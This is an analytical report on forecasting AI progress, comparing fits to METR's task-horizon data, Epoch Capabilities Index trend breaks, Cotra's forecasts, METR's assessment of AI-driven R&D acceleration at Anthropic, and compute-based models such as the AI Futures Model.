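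In the autumn of 2026, about eight months after Opus 4.6, the press reported a task horizon of one working week. This can't show which curve is right, because the likely range of 20 to 80 hours includes every entry in the eight-month column. The starting point, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, is just as uncertain, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 20 months to reach a working month from 5 hours, but only five months from 66 hours.

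### Four trajectories in one statistical model

In the LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss tested how well METR's results can distinguish such curves. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Moss used item-response theory, but also required the models' ability to follow a smooth curve over time and fitted the curve and the item-response model together. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from assumptions about plausible values and revises them using the data.

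Moss tried four shapes for ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic bends upward, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. Moss compared them by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to pick a winner. The forecasts for the 50% horizon were much further apart:

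| Shape of the ability curve | Reaches one month | 95% range | Reaches 125 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
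| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

Moss associates a task horizon of 125 years with an automated coder in the AI 2027 team's forecasting. Reaching that level from one month takes 10.6 doublings. This would take almost four years on the straight line, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic.

Moss's dates for a one-month task horizon are later than those in the worked comparison, partly because Moss's data end with GPT-5.2, before Opus 4.6. Moss may also be counting a month as about 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours, which would add two doublings, or nine months.

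Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the forecast dates, but the two curves' dates are still more than three years apart. For an 80% success rate on a randomly chosen task, the straight line reaches a 125-year task horizon in August 2034 and the quadratic reaches it in December 2030.

When Moss allowed the power law to bend upward or downward, the fit favoured an upward bend. This is evidence against a gradual slowdown within that family of curves, but not against a ceiling, because the saturating curve fits as well as the others. Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date. The estimated date hardly differed from the one Moss had initially assumed, so METR's results contained almost no information about it.

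A METR researcher replied that the group has results going back to GPT-2 and that some of these shapes would probably fit the early years badly. The researcher expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes scored even closer together, although no single smooth curve fit a visible kink in 2024 well. The true uncertainty is wider than the ranges in the table, because Moss treated METR's human times as exact.

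A forecaster who picks one of these curves is relying mainly on prior beliefs about how AI develops. Those beliefs may be reasonable, but the curve's close fit to the data adds almost no support to them.

### A hyperbola and a fitting error

In 2025, after METR published its result for GPT-5, a LessWrong user claimed that a hyperbola fitted the task horizons better than an exponential. The idea came from physics, where some quantities grow without limit as a material approaches a critical point. With an exponent of q = 1, the hyperbola's average squared error was a third of the exponential's, and larger values of q reduced it further. The fitted dates for an infinite horizon were 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3. The user thought values above 3 were implausible, partly because the corresponding exponents in physics are usually close to 1.

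Another user found an error in the code. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, but compared both curves by their errors on the horizons, which the exponential had not been fitted to minimise. A fit to logarithms gives a twofold error the same weight for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. A fit to the horizons themselves depends almost entirely on the newest models, because a tenfold error for GPT-2 is only a few seconds.

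When the second user fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the 0.209 of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The original author accepted the correction and added it to the post. The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not show that growth was exponential. The second user also found that a faster curve, the exponential of an exponential, was almost indistinguishable by eye from the ordinary exponential, and that a sigmoid had a smaller error than either.

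The dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have all passed, and the best agents still have a horizon of days. Those curves fit the past data poorly, and their forecasts have now failed too. A milder hyperbola, such as the AI 2027 rule, remains possible because it starts much closer to an exponential.

### Measuring agents against people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the standard measure hides hyperbolic growth in time horizons. METR holds the success rate fixed at 50% or 80%, but the people it timed succeeded less often as tasks got longer. Their fitted success rate is 50% at 98 minutes and 22% at 16 hours, and the post extrapolates it to about 3% at one month. It would be odd to require 50% from an agent before calling it human-level on month-long tasks of this kind, so the post defines the horizon as the longest task on which the agent is more reliable than METR's human testers.

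That length is where the two fitted success curves cross. If the agent has a 50% horizon h and slope b, and people have h_p and b_p, the crossing point t* satisfies

log t* = (b × log h − b_p × log h_p) / (b − b_p)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, already longer than the human horizon, but its success rate fell more steeply as tasks got longer. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where GPT-5 and the people METR tested both succeed about 36% of the time. GPT-5 is more reliable than they are on shorter tasks but less reliable on longer ones.

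By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The trend could be hyperbolic because the denominator, b − b_p, approaches zero as the agent's slope approaches the human one, which moves the crossing point towards infinity. An infinite horizon is meaningful here, since it means only that the agent beats people at every task length. The post compared the exponential and hyperbolic fits using a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the new measure, while the exponential received 55% for METR's 50% horizon. These results exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, according to the post, change with the choice of models.

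Under the fitted hyperbola, agents would overtake METR's human testers on tasks of every length on 2 September 2026. But METR says it didn't give the testers enough incentive to finish the long tasks, so their success rates are probably too low. The date moves to 28 December 2026 if better-motivated people would succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks, and to 16 April 2027 if they would succeed on 80%.

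Although these dates are fairly stable, the horizons behind them vary widely. The post's addendum on Claude Opus 4.5 gives it a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for the model before it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The figure is so large because Opus 4.5's slope of 0.40 is almost the same as the human slope of 0.38. With a slope of 0.45 and the same 50% horizon, it would have been about 1,700 hours. If people could do half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1 Codex Max under the same assumption. The post cautions against reading much into the 444 billion figure.

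A commenter objected that the slopes show no consistent trend. The ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon, which depends only on the slope, moved up and down between about 3.5 and 6.8 across OpenAI's models. The author answered that a regression on those models finds a trend, with a p-value of about 0.04, and that the trend gets stronger when Opus 4.5 is included. This is weak evidence for a curve that depends on the slope. When the author extrapolated the slopes alone, agents were projected to catch up with people only around 2029, with wide margins of error.

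METR's better predictions with a shared slope and its March 2026 correction also suggest that the slopes are unreliable. A shallow slope can reflect a weakness, namely failures on very short tasks. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on those tasks than the GPT-5 models, so part of its apparent jump past people came from these failures.

The proposal is right about what counts as human-level, and it would be useful if there were results from well-paid testers on long tasks. With the existing human results, it can't support a forecast of when growth becomes infinite.

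### A sigmoid with its midpoint in 2025

Ge and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in February 2026 that METR's results fit a levelling curve just as well. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection date was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection was far in the future.

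The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison is flawed in the same way as the one for the LessWrong hyperbola, because Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. A five-minute error is small for GPT-5 but as large as GPT-4's entire horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their curves have more parameters and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

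They also proposed a reason for growth to level off. In their second model, a horizon is the product of base ability, which comes from pretraining and ordinary post-training, and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are each a sigmoid in the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. Reasoning is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, base ability has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning has its inflection point at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over as the source of growth just as base ability was levelling off, and the two together looked like one exponential.

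Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, a product of k sigmoids, one per technology, with evenly spaced inflections. Each sigmoid grows exponentially long before its inflection, and the growth rates add in a product. With three technologies, the product starts at three times the growth rate of one, slows to about twice that of one after the first inflection and about the same as one after the second, and levels off after the third. Doubling times therefore lengthen when the set of technologies is fixed. METR's measured doubling times have shortened since 2024, which the simplified model can't reproduce. The fitted model can, because the boost from reasoning starts near zero and then adds growth.

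Later results count heavily against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, which the fit placed in June 2025. METR measured 94 minutes for o3 that April and 138 for GPT-5 that August, so the curve must have been between those values in June, with a ceiling between three and four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The comparison is not exact, because Ge and colleagues used METR's first suite. But even if the ceiling rises by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did on the newer suite, it is at most seven hours, far below the working week reported in the autumn of 2026.

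The model with two components has held up better, though not well. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026, when both should be at roughly seven hours. By then the reasoning component has just passed the middle of its curve, so it can at most roughly double the horizon. If base ability has nearly levelled off, the ceiling is around 14 hours, or 22 after allowing for the new suite. The reported horizon of a working week is almost twice the 22-hour ceiling, though the low end of its likely range is about 20 hours.

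Ge and colleagues didn't present either curve as a firm forecast, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible. The failure of the predicted ceiling doesn't refute their broader claim that a series of separate breakthroughs can look like one steady exponential, which lasts only as long as the breakthroughs continue. We can't tell from the task horizons whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is due.

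The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* makes a milder prediction. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026, the reported pace was still about tenfold a year.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

A forecaster who chooses an exponential still has to choose its slope. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure on its software tasks by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Extending the trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, gave somewhat under 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile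 of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

Cotra revised her forecast on 5 March, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Half of the doublings she had expected by December had happened within weeks of the forecast. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, given its margin of error, but the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer believed that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if it could still be measured.

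Each of these figures corresponds to a doubling time over the 13 months from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026:

| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time it implies |
|---|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.2 months |
| January, median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| January, 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |
| March | over 100 hours | under 3.0 months |

The median in Cotra's January forecast was a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Two weeks later, METR used its new task suite to estimate a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023. By that estimate, the trend Cotra had treated as optimistic was the average of the past three years.

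The 40-hour task horizon reported in the autumn of 2026 is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach only about 70 hours after another three months. The comparison with her guess isn't final, because METR's November update used new, more open-ended tasks, while her guess was about tasks like those in the old suite.

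## Evidence that the slope has changed

The slope of an exponential forecast depends on which past models go into the fit. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for fits beginning at three different dates, using both its first task suite and Time Horizon 1.1. The last column converts the Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times into yearly growth.

| Models released since | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
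|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The later the fit begins, the faster the growth looks. The margin of error for 2023 onward includes 196 days on the first suite, so those results were compatible with no change, but it excludes 196 days on the newer suite. METR gave no margin for the fits that begin in 2024, which rely on the fewest models. Starting in 2024 also makes growth look faster because it leaves out a flat stretch in 2023, when the March and November versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes on the newer suite.

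In November 2026, the press reported doubling times of 3.6 months and four months, or about 110 and 122 days. Both fall between METR's figures of 89 and 131 days. They don't suggest that horizon growth sped up again in 2026, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

### Fitting a break

Analysts often describe a change of pace with two straight lines that meet at a break:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

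Here y is an index score or the logarithm of a horizon, t is time and t₀ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The analyst tries many dates for t₀, fits the other three parameters for each, and keeps the date whose fit has the smallest total squared error.

Searching across many dates for a break makes the break look more certain than it is. If the true trend is straight and an analyst tests for a bend at one date chosen in advance, random scatter will produce a false bend one time in 20 at the usual 5% threshold. If the analyst tests ten unrelated dates, the chance of at least one false bend is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The method also puts a sharp corner where progress may have sped up gradually, a limitation that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI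 Benchmarks* acknowledges.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its break

METR's tasks are mostly software, so a broader measure is a useful check. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale with item-response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

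Epoch AI, which developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, fits all these numbers together. In a made-up example, an old benchmark has a difficulty of 115, a new one has a difficulty of 140, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model that scores 90% on the old benchmark then has a capability of 137, and one that scores 45% on the new benchmark has a capability of 138. The method can compare scores from different benchmarks in this way only if enough models have taken both to show how much harder the new one is.

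Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130. Under Epoch's formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor. But early and recent models were tested on largely different benchmarks, so a point gained in 2022 equals one gained in 2026 only if the formula is right across the whole range of scores.

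Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a break in the trend of capability index scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The fit uses only the 17 models that set a new record. Of 5,000 candidate break dates, 8 April 2024 fit best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. When Epoch AI resampled the data, 90% of the estimates of this ratio lay between 1.3 and 3.1, and 90% of the break dates lay between March 2023 and August 2024.

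Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise each adjustable parameter. The Akaike score was 43.6 for the bent line and 48.8 for the straight one. Lower is better, and the difference makes the bent line 13.5 times as well supported. Under the stricter Bayesian criterion, the factor was 5.7. The bent line also scored better in 90% of the resampled data sets on the Akaike criterion and in about 80% on the Bayesian one.

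Both criteria count the break date as one parameter, although a search over thousands of dates gives more freedom to fit random scatter than an ordinary parameter does. If the search counted as three parameters, the factor of 13.5 would drop to 1.8, and the stricter criterion would favour the straight line. Resampling doesn't remove this problem, because every resampled data set gets its own search. A more direct test would be to generate scores from a straight trend with realistic scatter and count how often the search finds a bend this large.

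The slow first segment also combines two different periods. In Epoch AI's scores, the record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, or about 13 points a year. Over the next year it rose by less than one point, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It then rose by about 16 points a year until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. As in OpenAI's loss record, the flat stretch after GPT-4 is the exception. Progress since early 2024 has clearly been faster than in 2023, but perhaps only a little faster than in 2022. The scores of the oldest models also have margins of error of ten points or more.

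### From index points to horizon doublings

GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, and its horizon is 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings. As a rule of thumb, that is about four index points per doubling. By June 2026 the record was 12.5 points above GPT-5, or about three doublings. That would extend GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes to 31 hours, which is consistent with the working week reported in the autumn.

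The conversion is less reliable for a single model. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into about 2.86 doublings in two months, which would have lengthened the horizon from 12 hours to 87. The best models of the following autumn had reported horizons of about 40 hours, so 87 was probably too high. Four index points correspond to one doubling, so a score that is four points too high doubles the predicted horizon.

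### Reasoning models as the cause

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a test that is less prone to fitting noise. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each, Epoch's analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record, predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

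The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the analysts could not settle on a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because developers have not trained models for its conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the record also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope could be hard to detect.

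When there are two separate trend lines, the record follows the slower one until the steeper one overtakes it, so the record's slope can increase even though neither line's slope changes. Epoch AI later estimated that the record has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. According to the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, horizons began growing faster around February or March 2024, at least six months before the first reasoning model, and several models without reasoning are on the faster trend. On METR's first suite, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Epoch AI instead places the break in METR's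 horizons in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. The two analyses use similar data but place the break more than half a year apart, so neither date is strong evidence for a cause.

Epoch AI's scores for models without reasoning rose by 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus and by 11 points in the year after it, so the average of 6 points a year describes neither period. Progress had already sped up before developers released reasoning models. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may have begun to improve models before they reasoned at length, or the rest of the industry may have needed a year to catch up with GPT-4.

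### The slowdown that reinforcement learning should have brought

If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, the growth should slow once reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training computation. When reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, the amount it uses can't grow much faster than total training computation for long.

If compute for reinforcement learning has been growing tenfold every four months while total compute grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning must eventually slow to the total's rate. Its growth would then fall from three factors of ten a year to 0.6. If each factor of ten brings the same improvement, the yearly improvement from reinforcement learning would fall by four-fifths. Forecasters who accepted this argument expected horizon doubling times to return from about 3.5 months to about seven during 2026 or 2027. The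 earlier gains would remain. Two years at the faster rate bring 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so horizons would stay about 11 times as long as on the old trend.

So far 2026 has not brought the slowdown. In Epoch AI's table, the record on the index rose by 12.6 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15 points a year from then until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model had beaten Fable 5 by early August, but an earlier record stood longer, for 104 days. The horizon doubling times reported in November are also much closer to 3.5 months than to seven.

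This is stronger evidence against the forecast than against the reasoning behind it. Gains from reinforcement learning may well have slowed while something else made up for the slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026, and developers were using their own models to do more of their research. The forecast also allowed for a slowdown in 2027.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

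Anthropic has said it will tighten its security and its monitoring of AI development if AI speeds up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. In August 2026 it reported that it had not reached this level and invited METR to check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal test scores, records of training compute, headcount and staff surveys. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

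In conclusions published on 5 November and quoted by thezvi, METR said Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

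That interval reflects chance variation in the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates also range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three such models, whose training ended between July and October.

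METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's compute grew, but growth at the old rate can only sustain the old pace. METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, then on the simplest reading AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

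The public evidence for the 80% is thin. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, notes that the acceleration began about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. It adds that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little research independently. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People answered the polls quickly, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company equally.

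Outsiders can't check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details could show others how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

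There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its judgement is less likely to reflect prior expectations. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In a later filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had crossed the threshold.

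### Other readings of the Anthropic result

A single large improvement can look like a change of slope. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year, and one unusually large training run adds another 7. The index rises 21 points that year, so the trend looks 1.5 times as steep, although the pace before and after the jump is the same. Ord makes this objection about Claude Mythos, which came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors. 80,000 Hours reports his estimate that, apart from that jump, the trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

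thezvi grants that the public models alone fit a one-time step at Mythos followed by the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. They are the best evidence against a temporary jump. However, there are only a few of them, they cover a few months, and Anthropic supplied the scores.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. The public scores in Epoch AI's table allow a rough comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI:

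| Company | Earlier period | Points per year | Later period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17.2 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16.5 |

By this measure Anthropic sped up 1.7 times and OpenAI did not speed up at all. Anthropic started the later period 3 points behind GPT-5 and ended it almost 1 point ahead of OpenAI's best model. That swing accounts for about a quarter of Anthropic's gain, and without it the acceleration would be about 1.3 times. Catching up therefore explains a good part of the change in the public scores, but probably not all of it. The estimate also depends on the end point. Claude Opus 5, which came six weeks after Fable 5, scored slightly lower, and a line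 that ends with Opus 5 rises by only 18 points a year. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced by it.

Another explanation is that money and other inputs grew faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue pays for chips, staff and training data. METR's finding about training compute rules out the most obvious way for money to speed up progress, but the public evidence doesn't show how much Anthropic's spending on experiments or data contributed.

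Combined revenue can also grow faster each year even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it increases. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

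Infobae reports METR's caution that growth during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may also exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work.

### The order of the breaks

| Measure | Date of the break | Pace afterwards compared with before |
|---|---|---|
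| ECI, best model from any company | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| METR's horizons, as fitted by Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

The ratios can't be ranked against each other because index points and units of loss have no common scale. The first two rows are also less independent than they seem. Both measures depend heavily on programming, so a shift in what developers trained for would change both slopes.

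The break in the ECI came well before the one in OpenAI's loss, even if it came in August 2024, the latest date in Epoch AI's range. Capability can therefore improve faster without loss falling faster, at least at the one company that has published a long record. The breaks in Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss are four months apart, too close to establish which came first, since the uncertainty about the ECI's break alone covers 17 months. Release dates add to this uncertainty because companies finish pretraining a model some time before they release it. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss also describe different companies, so comparing the index with the loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic would be more informative.

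The timing doesn't show that AI assistance caused both breaks either. Agents that could program for hours became available shortly before both, but by then OpenAI also had more chips and two years of unused research to apply.

The index has not yet started rising faster, despite the drop in OpenAI's loss. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the loss fell from about 0.88 to about 0.82, more than it fell in the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Over the same 11 weeks, the index rose from 158.7 to 161.1 in Epoch AI's table. That is about 11 points a year, slightly below the trend since 2024, though each score has a margin of error of two to three points.

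## Forecasts driven by compute and research effort

Task horizons keep growing exponentially only while AI companies keep adding chips, researchers and better algorithms at steady rates, and forecasters cannot predict a slowdown in any of these from past horizons. Some therefore predict the inputs and calculate progress from them. They can then also ask what happens once AI systems do part of the research and become an input themselves.

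### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that computation is the only input that matters. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. This gives

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the horizons lay close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with an ε of 0.454. The line fitted better when they used the Chinchilla formula to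 replace each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. But most of these horizons were converted from benchmark scores, and the comparison covers only two families.

With ε at 0.454, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues' estimate), effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The horizon then grows 3.3-fold a year (14^0.454), so it doubles about every seven months. This matches METR's long-run trend, but the match doesn't confirm the result, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5 from that trend.

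They assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute a company spends on experiments, λ is the return to more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. While E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles within months at λ/β times that of E. A company that buys chips more slowly therefore loses twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. In the example, if compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, the yearly gain in efficiency drops from 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold, and the horizon doubles every 14 months.

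Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Horizon | Delay compared with the seven-month trend |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One month, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% success | 7 years |
| One week, 50% success, if each increase in compute helps less than the last | 7 years |

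More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen in the years of slower growth. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving the growth of compute is then estimated to cut the growth of task horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

Horizons have since grown faster than the trend used to project these dates. The reported horizon in the autumn of 2026 was a working week, so a working month is only two doublings away. Even if each doubling took seven months, the horizon would reach a working month in early 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay for a month-long horizon therefore probably no longer applies, but the slowdown could still delay horizons of a year or more.

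In this model, growth in time horizons can speed up only if growth in compute does. METR found that training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is evidence against the model unless the company's compute for experiments grew faster than before. Whitfill and colleagues say their result holds only until AI labour can speed up research without more chips.

### The AI Futures Model

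The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, builds that possibility into its AI Futures Model. The model's first milestone is an automated coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster enters estimates of future compute and staff numbers and chooses the task horizon that an automated coder would need. The model restates METR's trend in terms of effective compute instead of dates, then calculates how much effective compute that horizon requires.

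The share of coding that AI can do rises along an S-curve. Automated coding adds to the company's research labour, which improves algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which automates more coding. A later stage covers research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Once AI systems have better taste than people, each experiment is more informative, and progress can speed up even after AI does all the coding.

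This feedback can produce faster-than-exponential growth, as can the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, as in the AI 2027 forecast with shrinking doubling times. Fits to past horizons can't determine how much less compute each doubling takes. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

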